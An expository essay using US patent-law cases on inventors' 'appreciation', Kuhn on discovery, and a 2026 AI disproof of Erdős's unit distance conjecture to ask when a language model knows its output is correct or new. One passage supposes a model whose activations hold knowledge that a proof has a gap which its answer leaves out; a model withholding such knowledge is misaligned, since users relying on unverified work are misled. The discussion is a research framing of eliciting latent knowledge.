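# When does an AI model appreciate what it has produced?

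## What there is to recognise in a result

In United States patent law, appreciation is a maker's understanding, at the time, that the thing made has the features that define an invention. American courts developed the requirement because people sometimes make a new substance by accident without noticing, and a judge must then decide whether the accident counts. AI models now produce proofs, molecules and designs that specialists judge to be correct and important, but it is often unclear whether the model also held the information that its result was correct or important. The courts' experience is useful here because appreciation is a test of knowledge that can be applied to a person or a model.

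The kind of case the courts had in mind began in 1984, when Naoko Tanese, a postdoctoral researcher in Stephen Goff's laboratory at Columbia University, made about 100 random mutants of a viral gene. The gene encodes reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and also destroys the RNA it has copied. An enzyme that copied without destroying would let biologists reuse the same RNA template, making gene cloning more efficient. Two of the mutants, H7 and H8, encoded such an enzyme. Tests late that year could not show this, because the bacteria used to produce the mutant enzymes also make their own RNA-destroying enzyme. Goff sequenced the two genes in 1986, and a new test in March 1987 established what their enzymes did. These dates come from *Invitrogen Corporation v. Clontech Laboratories, Inc* (2005), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases.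 It is not obvious whether the laboratory knew what it had in 1984, in 1986 or only in 1987.

A language model can raise the same difficulty. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only barely faster than n. The model disproved this, in what Quanta Magazine called the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. OpenAI had been trying the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people later improved the exposition. OpenAI staff then asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician who knew the relevant number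 theory, to check the argument. The proof therefore existed before the people who had it knew whether it was right, which raises the question of whether the model already had that information.

### Feature, correctness, novelty and importance

"Knowing what one has made" can mean at least four things: recognising that the result has a given feature, that it is correct or works, that it is new, or that it is important. Evidence about one of these objects of appreciation is often poor evidence about another.

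| Object | The mutant enzymes | The unit distance proof |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | They copy RNA without destroying it | Its point sets have more unit distances than Erdős thought possible |
| Correctness | They work well enough to use | Every step follows |
| Novelty | Nobody had made such an enzyme | Nobody had disproved the conjecture |
| Importance | They make gene cloning more efficient | It settles a famous problem and links two fields |

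In the mathematical case, Erdős's construction used a square grid, whose points can be treated as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He chose a length that many Gaussian integers share. Adding any of them to a grid point gives another point at that distance, so rescaling the grid to make the distance 1 produces many unit distances. For n points, there are about n raised to the power 1 + c/log log n, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, in which the number of suitable differences grows fast enough to keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, however large n becomes.

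That fixed excess is the defining feature of the new point sets. The model proved that it exists but gave no value for it. Alon and colleagues published a simplified argument that gives an excess of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin raised it to 0.014. Someone could claim the same feature in a proof with a faulty step, so correctness needs separate evidence.

Novelty and importance are different because they depend on facts outside the result. Rereading a proof won't show whether it has been published before. George Dantzig, the inventor of linear programming, gave a well-known example in *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986). In his first year at Berkeley, he arrived late to a class taught by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and copied down two problems from the blackboard, assuming they were homework. A few days later he apologised to Neyman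 for taking so long to do them, because they had seemed a little harder than usual. About six weeks after that, Neyman came to his house with an introduction he had written for one of the solutions so that it could be sent out for publication. Both problems were famous and unsolved, and Dantzig said this was his "first inkling" that there was anything special about them.

Dantzig knew what he had proved and was confident enough in it to hand it in. He had no idea that it was new or that anyone would care. (The evidence is his own recollection, some 45 years later. A patent court would ask for corroboration, meaning evidence independent of the maker's word.)

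Experts who judged the unit distance proof divided along similar lines. Litt was soon convinced that the proof was correct and found the result exciting, but he left fuller comment on its interest to people who knew the area better. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment, but that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, judges the importance of an AI-generated proof by whether it has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. He gave this proof a qualified yes, because it showed that number theory was more relevant to such questions than people had suspected but brought no powerful new geometric tools.

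Identifying what was new in the proof also took some work. Alon and colleagues found that much of the machinery was already in the literature, including the infinite towers of number systems the proof relies on. A new ingredient they identified was the use of number systems of unbounded degree, whereas earlier counting arguments of this kind had kept the degree fixed. A maker could therefore correctly believe that a proof is new while misidentifying the new part.

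A model working on a famous open problem is likely to be in a different position from Dantzig's. Its training text probably includes discussions of the unit distance problem, so it may well have the information that a valid disproof would be new and important. But it may lack the information that the argument it has just written is valid. If it describes its own proof as historic, that is therefore little evidence of appreciation, because it could describe a flawed proof the same way.

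### What patent law asks of the maker

Patent lawyers divide the making of an invention into two steps. The first is conception, when the inventor forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The second is reduction to practice. Seymore, a patent scholar, explains in the *Washington University Law Review* (2025) that an inventor can do this by making the invention and finding that it works for its purpose, or by filing a patent application that teaches a skilled person how to make and use it. He argues that research often doesn't follow this sequence, particularly in chemistry, but the courts start from it.

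The dates of the two steps mattered because, for most of its history, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent. Someone who conceived an invention first could defeat a rival who built it sooner, provided the first had worked towards building it with reasonable diligence. Congress replaced this rule in the America Invents Act of 2011, and priority now depends on who files first. Patents under the old rule will remain in force until at least 2034.

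Seymore gives an example in which a patent's validity depends on a few days. An inventor makes a new material by accident on 30 May 2011, a journal article disclosing the same material appears on 1 June, and the inventor identifies the material on 2 June. The inventor files an application on 30 June, obtains a patent and later sues a competitor, who produces the article. Although the inventor had already made the material when the article appeared, the patent is invalid because the inventor did not yet have a definite idea of what the material was. Under the old rule, courts repeatedly had to decide what a maker understood on a particular day, and their decisions form an unusually large body of cases on the subject.

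The Federal Circuit's *Dow Chemical Company v. Astro-Valcour, Inc* (2001) addressed how much a maker had to understand to count as an earlier inventor. In March and August 1984, employees of Astro-Valcour made polyethylene foam, using isobutane gas to expand the plastic and an additive to keep the foam stable. They were following the patent of a Japanese company, from which Astro-Valcour bought a licence. A scientist at Dow conceived the same foam in late August, and Dow patented it. When Astro-Valcour challenged the patents, Dow replied that nobody at Astro-Valcour could be an earlier inventor, because nobody there thought they had invented anything. One employee had said that the technology "was brought in from Japan".

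The court ruled against Dow. It held that an inventor has to appreciate what he has made, but need not appreciate that it is patentable. The employees knew what had gone into the foam and could see that it was good. They testified that they were "elated", and their company had bought its licence eleven days after the first trial run, which the court took as a sign of confidence that the foam would serve its purpose.

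The court also found that the employees had seen the foam's "significance", so the case does not decide what happens to a maker who misses it. The *Invitrogen* ruling better supports leaving importance out. In it, the Federal Circuit required the maker to have understood that the creation had the features that make up the invention, and this test does not include importance. Correctness does matter in one sense, because the idea must be of an invention that works.

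It is less clear whether the maker must recognise that the result is new. Astro-Valcour's staff believed they were applying someone else's process, so a maker evidently need not believe that he is first. Yet the Federal Circuit also wrote in *Invitrogen* of an "emerging recognition of something new", and it relied on an older case that an inventor lost because he never noticed that his catalyst contained a different form of alumina. The rulings are consistent if the maker must see that the thing differs from what he already had but need not know whether anyone else has made it. On that reading, Dantzig would qualify if theorems could be patented. So would a model that recognised what its proof established and that the proof held, whether or not it believed the proof was the first.

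### Finding that something is, and finding what it is

Historians of science have had the same trouble dating discoveries. Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used oxygen as his main example. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele was the first claimant to prepare a fairly pure sample, but Kuhn set him aside because his work was published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, collected the gas from heated red oxide of mercury. He took it for nitrous oxide in 1774, and in 1775 for common air with less than its usual quantity of phlogiston, the substance chemists of the time believed burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, in France, reported early in 1775 that it was ordinary air in a purer form. By 1777 he had concluded that it was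 a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

Kuhn thought it was a mistake to ask which day someone discovered oxygen. He wrote that discovering a new sort of thing involves "recognizing both that something is and what it is", which takes time when nobody has the right concepts ready. Priestley had the gas but misidentified it. Kuhn pointed out that if holding the gas were enough, everyone who had ever bottled air would have discovered oxygen.

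The tests available at the time made the new gas harder to recognise. Priestley and Lavoisier both mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what remained. The new gas left about one volume, as common air did, so both men identified it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left. Goff's laboratory had a comparable problem in 1984, although its test result was unclear rather than misleading.

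The two halves of a discovery can also come in the other order. Kuhn made this point in a 1962 article in *Science* but left it out of the book, as the philosopher Samuel Schindler notes in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not know whether it existed until they detected it in 2012 and 2013. A model given a conjecture is closer to this case. The problem defines what a counterexample would be, and the model has to recognise that its own text contains one. The Columbia mutants belong with oxygen, because Goff's team was studying what mutations did to the virus and had not set out to make the enzyme. As Schindler observes in *Scientific Discovery* (2015), Kuhn drew his examples from the natural sciences, so applying the distinction to mathematics stretches it somewhat.

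Schindler also asks how correct a discoverer's idea of the thing has to be, a question Kuhn left open. Lavoisier believed to the end of his life that oxygen gas contained caloric, a supposed substance of heat. J. J. Thomson, whom physicists credit with discovering the electron in 1897, did not know that electrons behave partly as waves. If the idea had to be entirely right, hardly anyone would count as having discovered anything. Patent law, for its own purposes, requires the inventor of a chemical compound to be able to define it well enough to tell it from other materials, and to say how to obtain it. By that standard, Lavoisier's views on caloric would probably not have counted against him. The standard is also sensible for models, which may hold odd or incomplete ideas about a result and still reliably distinguish it from a failed attempt.

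### Where a model's knowledge could be

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of values that its developers set by training it on text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers in a series of layers, with each layer using the previous layer's results for that token and earlier ones. It uses the final layer's results to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the model writes even a proof of many pages one token at a time.

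A network's activations are the numbers it computes while producing its output. Users do not normally see these numbers, which may carry information that does not appear in the output. Researchers try to read this information with probes, small classifiers trained to detect, for example, whether an answer is correct.

A model doesn't have to establish that a proof is right before printing it, and it prints wrong proofs in much the same tone. After verifying the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on the problem with varying amounts of computation. On this view, a given run may or may not produce a correct proof. A correct proof is evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show whether the model could have told that run from a failed one.

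Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. It is the closest thing to a laboratory notebook that a model leaves. In the unit distance case, Alon and colleagues quote a passage in which the model considers where counterexamples might come from and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model judged this direction promising before it had a proof to assess, so a reader looking for appreciation would want a later passage in which it checks the finished argument. However, OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, as Smithsonian Magazine reported, and Gowers raised the possibility that the model does a good deal of additional thinking behind each step it writes down.

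This matters because people increasingly use models for work they cannot easily check. If a model's activations contain the information that a proof has a gap, but its answer leaves this out, the user is relying on a proof the model could have warned them about. Researchers call the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". If the information isn't in the model, no questioning will recover it, and someone has to test the result itself, as Goff's laboratory eventually did with its enzymes.

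## Court cases on inventions their makers did not recognise

Most of the early rulings on appreciation came from disputes between chemists. When two parties claimed the same invention under the old first-to-invent rule, the US Patent Office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had made it first. A party that filed later could win by proving an earlier date of invention. Sometimes an old sample or photograph showed that the later filer had made the substance first, without realising what it was. Judges at the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the predecessor of the Federal Circuit, then had to decide whether that person had invented it.

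### Making a substance without recognising it

Llewellyn Heard worked for the Standard Oil Company of Indiana on catalysts for reforming, which turns low-octane gasoline into high-octane gasoline. The catalysts consisted of platinum supported on alumina, an aluminium oxide with several crystal forms. In 1949, while following a published method, Heard accidentally made a batch that he called "ammonia aged". It worked well, and similar batches from 1950 were described as "one of the most active reforming catalysts prepared to date".

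The support in these batches contained eta-alumina, whereas earlier catalysts used the gamma form. Nothing in Heard's records suggests that he noticed the difference. Chemists could identify eta-alumina only by X-ray diffraction, and the procedures of the time were not suited to detecting it. After several runs, the 1949 catalyst went into a locked cage with other spent catalysts. On 23 April 1952, William Burton and three colleagues applied for a patent on reforming with platinum on eta-alumina. Standard's researchers tested the 1949 sample in 1954 and the 1950 samples in 1961, and found eta-alumina in both.

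Standard argued that Heard had a catalyst that worked, knew how to make it again, and lacked only a name for his discovery. In *Heard v. Burton* (1964), the judges of the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals agreed that the name was irrelevant but ruled against Standard. They said Heard would have had to know that his support was better than gamma-alumina, that it contained a different crystalline form of alumina, and that this form was responsible for the improvement. He had not known that it contained a different form. The judges thought the locked cage supported this conclusion, because the samples would probably have stayed there if Standard had not become interested again after Burton filed.

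Standard also had an excuse, since eta-alumina was not named until an article of July 1950 and Heard could hardly have looked for it in 1949. The Patent Office's board answered that Standard could have run the analysis at any time before Burton's filing date. Heard's ignorance may have been reasonable, but that did not help him, because the issue was what he knew.

Heard had recognised that his catalyst worked but not the feature that defined the invention, which are two of the four objects of appreciation. A model could likewise have the information that a program it wrote passes every test, but not that the program uses a new method. The third item on the judges' list, knowing what caused the improvement, is more demanding than the rest, and the Federal Circuit left it out when it later stated the test in *Invitrogen*.

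In *Langer v. Kaufman* (1972), decided by the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the later filer had X-ray evidence from the time, which Heard's company had lacked. A technician working under the inventor Langer made samples of a titanium trichloride catalyst, used for making plastics, in May and June 1956. The purple kind of titanium trichloride exists in three forms, which chemists tell apart by their X-ray patterns, and the disputed invention was a composition with one particular pattern. Langer's co-inventor, Tornqvist, sent the samples for X-ray analysis and had photographs of the patterns by August. Kaufman's side first filed in May 1957. When Tornqvist testified in 1968, he identified the gamma form from the old photographs.

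The judges accepted that Langer's group had made the gamma form in 1956. However, there was no evidence that anybody had interpreted the photographs that year, and the judges agreed with the board that Tornqvist's 1968 reading "cannot be dated back". The patent application of December 1956 also counted against the group, because it described the catalyst as purple and gave its X-ray pattern simply as that of titanium trichloride, which would have been equally true of older products.

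Langer's group relied on *Spero v. Ringold* (1967), an earlier case from the same court. Spero had written a draft patent application for a steroid, and the parties disputed the orientation of one group of atoms in the molecule. The court took later evidence into account and concluded that Spero must have appreciated the orientation when he wrote the draft, because any competent chemist reading it at the time would have recognised it. The judges in *Langer* found Spero's case different because chemists did not yet know of the new form of titanium trichloride in 1956, so the court could not assume that anyone had recognised it.

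The *Spero* inference assumes that the maker reads as well as other specialists do. This is a fair assumption about a steroid chemist, but a language model can write a technical passage without being able to interpret it reliably. Anyone applying the inference to a model would first have to show that the model can recognise the same feature in text it did not write.

### Makers who did recognise what they had

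In *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals ruled for the inventors who had filed second. The invention was a new crystalline form of the antibiotic ampicillin. The known form contained water and did not keep well. In 1962 a pilot plant at the drug company Bristol-Myers, using a process developed by Herbert Silvestri and David Johnson, produced a nearly water-free form that kept better. Norman Grant and Harvey Alburn applied for a patent on this form on 26 December 1962. Silvestri and Johnson filed their competing application only after a lawyer for their side had seen Grant's patent and asked whether the company had ever made the compound. The Patent Office's board, suspicious of this history, had ruled for Grant.

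The appeal judges considered separately whether Bristol had made the new form in 1962 and whether anyone had recognised it that year, which the board had treated as one question. On the first, they accepted testimony from Joseph Bomstein, the company's infrared expert, although he gave it after Grant's patent had issued. But his later identification of the samples could not show that anyone had recognised the new form in 1962. Johnson recalled that he and Silvestri had done so in about April of that year, so the judges looked for records from the time that confirmed this.

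On 7 April an employee compared the infrared spectrum of one lot with the standard and wrote in his notebook, "2nd crystalline form, bands much sharper than normal P50" (P50 was the company's code name for ampicillin). A card for another lot, probably written later that month, listed two possible explanations for an odd spectrum, "Second Polymorph?" and "More Amorphous?" By July a colleague had recorded that two further lots "confirm Form two". In November the company asked the Food and Drug Administration for regulations that would let it sell the new form.

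The patent claim defined the new form partly by its lack of chemically bound water. Bristol's water test could not tell bound water from water present as an impurity, so its staff could not have described the new form in quite those terms. The judges said it was enough that the company could recognise the form by its spectrum and low water content. This standard is helpful when the maker is a model, because whatever its activations encode about a result may not match the terms a specialist would use.

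In the 2001 dispute over plastic foam between Dow and Astro-Valcour, Dow cited *Heard* and *Silvestri* in its own favour, but the Federal Circuit relied on both cases in its reply. It said that Heard had failed because he did not know what his catalyst contained, whereas Astro-Valcour's staff knew what was in their foam. The staff wrongly believed that the foam was a Japanese invention. The Patent Office concluded in 1996 that the Japanese patent did not disclose what Dow claimed.

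The court also considered how Astro-Valcour behaved. The company bought its licence, and five days after the August production run an employee wrote to the Japanese firm that he was pleased with the results and expected the licence to give Astro-Valcour an advantage over the rest of the industry. Such conduct is good evidence that people believe a product works, but weaker evidence that they have recognised a particular feature. Standard Oil could have built a refinery around Heard's catalyst without knowing that it contained eta-alumina.

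### What Goff's laboratory knew, date by date

Invitrogen held three patents on reverse transcriptase that copies RNA without destroying it, and it sued Clontech, which sold kits containing such enzymes. Clontech argued that Stephen Goff's laboratory at Columbia had invented the enzyme first. Invitrogen had made its own version on 27 January 1987. The trial court decided, without a trial on this point, that Goff had conceived the invention in December 1984, or in January 1986 at the latest. Invitrogen then accepted a judgment that 221 of its patent claims were invalid and appealed to the Federal Circuit. The main question on appeal was whether Goff had understood, before 27 January 1987, what mutants H7 and H8 were.

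| Date | Event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Naoko Tanese makes about 100 mutants, including H7 and H8, and tests them inconclusively | The enzymes exist |
| 1986 | Goff sequences the genes for H7 and H8 | He knows where the mutations are |
| End of 1986 | After many failed tests, Goff suspects that the mutants lack the RNA-destroying activity | He may hold the necessary belief |
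| 27 January 1987 | Invitrogen makes its enzyme | Goff's understanding has to be earlier than this |
| 7 March 1987 | A new test shows that H7 and H8 copy RNA without destroying it | Goff knows what he has |

Making the mutants was not enough because nobody in the laboratory had reason to single out those two. Biologists did not know whether an enzyme could have the copying activity without the destroying activity, since both might have depended on the same part of the protein. When lawyers asked Goff when he had decided to make such an enzyme, he said, "There was no reason to have one in our minds."

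In the same answer Goff said "the belief was that we had them", which sounds like a claim to have known, but he also said he had not known how to characterise them. The two remarks are consistent if he thought some of the 100 mutants probably lacked the activity but did not know which. The laboratory could have found out in 1984 by purifying each mutant enzyme, which would have removed the bacterial enzyme that was interfering with the test. Goff thought this would take too long for so many mutants and developed a new test instead.

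Goff learned from sequencing how the genes had changed, but the appeal judges found no evidence that a biologist in 1986 could have worked out the enzyme's properties from the sequence alone. The trial court had also not identified any evidence from the time that supported Goff's supposed belief, or explained how it knew that he had looked at and understood such evidence. The appeal judges therefore rejected both of the trial court's dates.

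The suspicion at the end of 1986 was more promising evidence of appreciation. Goff said that the failed tests had given "hints of things working badly", and that a researcher develops "a feel for what's likely to be the result later". He had kept working until March because he needed reliable results to publish. Invitrogen argued that he was effectively admitting he did not yet know. The court disagreed, because readiness to publish depends on journal requirements and career pressure, and a legal test based on it would reward researchers for rushing into print. The judges pointed out that Silvestri had won under an even stricter standard of proof although some of his evidence was ambiguous, so appreciation does not require conclusive results.

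Clontech still needed evidence from the time to support Goff's suspicion, and it struggled to provide any. Its best evidence was a set of notebook entries from January 1987 by Monica Roth, another researcher in the laboratory. She had added the RNA-destroying enzyme to samples involving H7, and Clontech argued that she would have done so only if H7 lacked that activity. But this was a lawyer's interpretation, and no expert explained what the entries meant. Goff had also testified that Roth was studying a different function of the enzyme, which suggested that he had not drawn Clontech's conclusion from her work. An expert for Clontech said it was "clear" that Goff had conceived the invention in 1984, but he gave no explanation that the court could use.

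The appeal judges vacated the ruling, which means that they cancelled it and sent the question back. Invitrogen wanted them to reverse it, so that Goff's claim to an earlier date would fail for good. A judge who decides a point without a trial must read any disputed evidence in favour of the side that would lose. The ruling could not stand because the evidence, read in Invitrogen's favour, did not prove that Goff knew before 27 January. The judges declined to reverse it because, if the evidence was read in Clontech's favour, a jury might believe Goff about his suspicion and find enough in the laboratory's earlier results to support it. They therefore did not decide whether the suspicion was enough.

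### The parts of the test

Taken together, these rulings require four things of somebody who claims to have appreciated a result by a given date:

1. The maker believed that the thing had the feature that defines the invention.
2. The maker held this belief by that date.
3. Objective evidence available at the time would have led a skilled person to the same conclusion.
4. The maker had considered this evidence and understood what it showed.

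Heard never formed the belief. Langer's group had the evidence, but nothing linked it to a belief. Goff probably met the first two requirements in late 1986, and the court left the other two for trial. The patent office's manual for its examiners, the MPEP, has a shorter version. Its section 2138.04, *Conception* (2019), requires "contemporaneous recognition and appreciation of the invention", but notes that the section has limited application under the first-to-file rule.

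The third and fourth requirements exist because an inventor's own account is unreliable. Someone who stands to gain a patent has a motive to remember understanding everything from the start, and the Federal Circuit said it requires corroboration because of the danger of such after-the-fact accounts. An outsider's interpretation cannot replace the maker's own understanding either. The MPEP cites *Bosies v. Benedict* (1994), in which someone who was not an inventor testified about the meaning of a symbol in an inventor's notebook. The court held that this testimony could not establish what the symbol meant, because it did not show what the inventors had in mind.

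Courts and boards have required different amounts of evidence. The board in *Heard* required a preponderance, enough to show that the claim was more likely true than not. Silvestri had to prove his case beyond reasonable doubt, and Clontech needed clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the two. The standard depends on the kind of proceeding and what is at stake. Researchers studying a model can choose their own standard without changing what has to be proved.

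The date of recognition matters for a model even when it has no rival. If a user tells a model that its proof is correct, the model will probably agree, so its agreement shows very little. Evidence that it recognised the proof has to come from before anyone told it whether the proof was correct. For the unit distance proof, this would mean before OpenAI's staff or the mathematicians they consulted told the model anything about whether the argument held.

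The fourth requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose a model writes a proof, runs a program that checks some of the steps, and then states that the proof is correct. The model made a statement at the time and objective evidence exists, but it might have made the same statement if the program had reported an error. A researcher could test this by changing the program's report and seeing whether the statement changes too. If it doesn't, the model is much like Langer's group, which had good evidence on file that nobody had used.

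In *Atypical Inventions*, Seymore (2011) argues that patent doctrine is structurally biased against people who invent by accident. Somebody who plans an invention forms the idea first and can claim that early date, but somebody who stumbles on one can form the idea only after the thing exists. Seymore adds in his 2025 article that scientists generally do not care whether a new thing came about by design or by accident. His complaint is reasonable as a view about who should receive a patent, but it is a much weaker objection to the courts' account of knowledge, because the accidental inventor learned what the thing was only after making it.

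### Why a later success does not prove earlier knowledge

The law does not let inventors backdate their understanding of an invention. Lawyers call this the rule against *nunc pro tunc* conception, from the Latin for "now for then". If Goff showed in March 1987 that H7 lacked the destroying activity, he must have understood this in March, but not necessarily when Tanese made H7. In an earlier case, *Gianladis v. Kass* (Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, 1963), a chemist analysed an old sample in 1961 and apparently found the disputed ingredients. The analysis could not establish that the inventor had completed the invention when the sample was made.

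The rule allows some later evidence. The court in *Silvestri* used later testimony to show what the ampicillin had been, and Goff could testify years afterwards about what he had suspected in 1986. But a court will not treat a later discovery about an invention as proof of what its maker believed earlier.

A good reason for this, unrelated to patents, is that people who know how something turned out tend to read old records in that light. Clontech's lawyers went through three years of notebooks knowing that H7 and H8 were the important mutants, and they found signs that Goff had been "focused" on them as early as December 1984. The judges looked at the same pages and found lists of several mutants in which H7 and H8 had no special place. A researcher who knows that a model's proof is historic could easily make the same mistake when reading the model's chain of thought.

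The rule also applies to models. Nobody can now examine what Tornqvist believed in 1956, but a model's developers can keep an exact copy of the model and rerun it on the same text, which may recover the activations it had when it wrote the proof. This is closer to being able to question the chemist in 1956. The evidence is still not conclusive, because a probe trained afterwards to read those activations is somebody else's later interpretation of old data, as Tornqvist's was of the photographs.

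### Two rules that do not require recognition

In other parts of the law, an invention can count as disclosed even though nobody noticed it. A patent claim is invalid if an earlier publication disclosed the invention, which lawyers call anticipation. Under the doctrine of inherent anticipation, the publication need not mention the invention if following its instructions necessarily produces it.

In *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2003), the Federal Circuit took this doctrine further than earlier cases had. Schering patented loratadine, an antihistamine it sold as Claritin, in 1981. The body converts loratadine into a second antihistamine, DCL, which Schering patented separately in 1987. Other companies wanted to sell loratadine once the first patent expired. Schering sued them under the second, because every patient who took their tablets would make DCL.

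The court held that the 1981 patent had already disclosed DCL, although it never mentioned the compound. The patent described giving loratadine to patients, and all 864 patients in the studies that the generic companies presented had produced DCL. The court did not require anyone to have recognised this in 1981, and it accepted later evidence as proof. It reasoned that the public may go on using what earlier patents and publications have taught, "regardless of whether or not they understand their complete makeup". Otherwise a company could let one patent expire and use another to stop people doing what the first described.

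Schering cited older cases in which the Supreme Court had said that accidental, unappreciated results do not anticipate an invention. The Federal Circuit replied that in those cases nobody had shown that the earlier process produced the invention, whereas DCL forms every time under normal conditions. It also distinguished a 1964 ruling about an isotope of americium. An earlier nuclear process might have produced that isotope, but at most a billionth of a gram in forty tons of radioactive material, which was too little to detect.

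In its second *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals* decision (2003), the Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case, and two judges objected. Pauline Newman wrote that the patent statute defines "invention" to include discovery, so a compound nobody knew about should not become unpatentable merely because it already existed. She agreed that the generic companies should win, but on the simpler ground that they were only doing what the expired patent described. Alan Lourie accepted that DCL would be unpatentable if the drug had already been in public use, but objected that a routine passage about dosage had not taught anyone how to make DCL.

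In *Inherency*, Burk and Lemley (2005) argue that the outcomes of these cases have depended on whether the public already had the benefit of the hidden element, and never really on whether anyone knew about it. This would explain why Heard's catalyst and Schering's compound fared differently. The catalyst sat in a locked cage, where it was no use to the public, while anyone could learn from the 1981 patent how to use loratadine.

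That purpose does not carry over to a question about knowledge. A correct proof in a model's output benefits its readers whether or not the model knew it was correct, just as patients benefited from DCL before anyone had identified it. This benefit would be relevant to deciding who may use the proof, but it does not help determine what the model knew.

Copyright law treats accidents differently again. The Second Circuit's *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* (1951) concerned mezzotint engravings of paintings no longer under copyright. A rival that had copied the engravings argued that they were not original enough to protect. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that they would qualify even if the engravers had departed from the paintings by mistake. Bad eyesight or "a shock caused by a clap of thunder" might produce a sufficiently different picture, and an author who hits on a variation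 unintentionally "may adopt it as his and copyright it". Frank added Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw his sponge in anger, and got the effect he wanted from the splash.

The passage about accidents was not essential to the decision, because there was evidence that the engravers had not been trying to imitate the paintings exactly. The reasoning depends on copyright requiring little of an author and giving only limited protection in return. A work is original if its author did not copy it, and the owner cannot stop someone else from producing the same thing independently. Two mapmakers who survey the same coast can each own the copyright in an identical map. A patent holder can stop even people who reached the invention on their own, so the law demands much more from an inventor, including being first. Because copyright demands less,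 it hardly matters what an engraver understood when the accident happened.

Adoption is some evidence of knowledge, because choosing to keep an accident usually involves noticing it. The choice is evidence of what the maker recognised when choosing, but little evidence of what they recognised when the accident happened. If a model produces a thousand candidate molecules and then selects one for a reason that holds up, the selection may show that the model appreciates that molecule, even if it produced it at random. If a chemist makes the selection, it is evidence of what the chemist appreciates.

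## Inventions conceived only when they are made

Llewellyn Heard's catalyst and the Columbia mutants existed before anyone had a definite idea of what they were. More often, an inventor has the idea first and then builds the thing. In chemistry and biology these steps can be hard to separate, because an inventor may be unable to form a complete idea until an experiment succeeds. American courts apply a rule called simultaneous conception and reduction to practice to such inventions. The same difficulty arises when a model writes the structure of a molecule that nobody has made. The structure may reflect a definite idea of an invention, or it may be a guess that chemists later find to be right.

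### Guesses and research plans

*The Doctrine of Simultaneous Conception and Reduction to Practice* (Asher, 2003) traces the rule to an 1890 treatise by the patent scholar William Robinson. Robinson considered an inventor who guesses that a substance will serve some purpose, tries it, and finds that it does. He argued that this person has only a conjecture until the experiment succeeds. The first person to make the invention work is therefore also the first to conceive it.

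The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals adopted this reasoning fifty years later in *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), a dispute over an insecticide. Insects vary widely in which poisons harm them, and the right way to apply a poison depends on the insect and its surroundings. Chemists also knew of no relation between a compound's structure and its effect on insects, so nobody could have predicted from the formula that this one would work. The judges dated conception to the day tests showed the compound was toxic to mosquito larvae.

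*Alpert v. Slatin* (1962) concerned the invention of a process for making titanium metal by electrolysis. To show that he had the idea early, Alpert relied on a proposal, based on thermodynamic theory, to explore whether such a process could deposit the metal. Difficulties followed at every step, and the judges treated the proposal as a mere hope. Two years later, they took a similar view of the element americium. Nobody could have predicted its properties or the exact procedure for making it, so its discoverer could not have conceived it before producing a detectable amount.

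The Federal Circuit extended the rule to genes in *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), which concerned the gene for erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates red blood cell production. The court treated the gene as a complex chemical compound. To conceive such a compound, an inventor must be able to distinguish it from other materials, for example by its structure, and know how to obtain it. Nobody could do this until someone had isolated the gene, so even a good plan for finding it was not conception.

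In a later case about the gene for a type of interferon, *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), the court required isolation even if isolating the gene was routine. It was worried about people who know only what they want a substance to do. Seymore quotes its explanation that the patent system exists to promote the disclosure of inventions, "not of research plans". A model can easily describe what a substance should do, but if it proposes "a small molecule that blocks this protein", it has only restated the problem. If it writes out a particular structure and a way to make it, it has provided what the court found missing in *Amgen*.

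*Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001) added that conception is incomplete if a plan needs extensive research before its author can reasonably expect the claimed result. The judges assessed this by what a skilled person at the time could have predicted. Hitzeman claimed a process in which yeast would produce a viral protein and then assemble it into particles. Yeast had never done this, and Hitzeman only hoped it would. Even two years after succeeding, he apparently did not know how the particles formed. The case became important again in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025), a Federal Circuit ruling on gene editing.

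### An inventor need not know that it will work

Unlike in the insecticide and gene cases, an inventor in an unpredictable field can sometimes conceive an invention without testing it, as the Federal Circuit held in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994). Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using the compound AZT to treat HIV infection. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health then confirmed that it acted against the virus, and later trials showed that it worked in patients. The court held that the company's scientists had already conceived the treatment, because an inventor "need not know that his invention will work".

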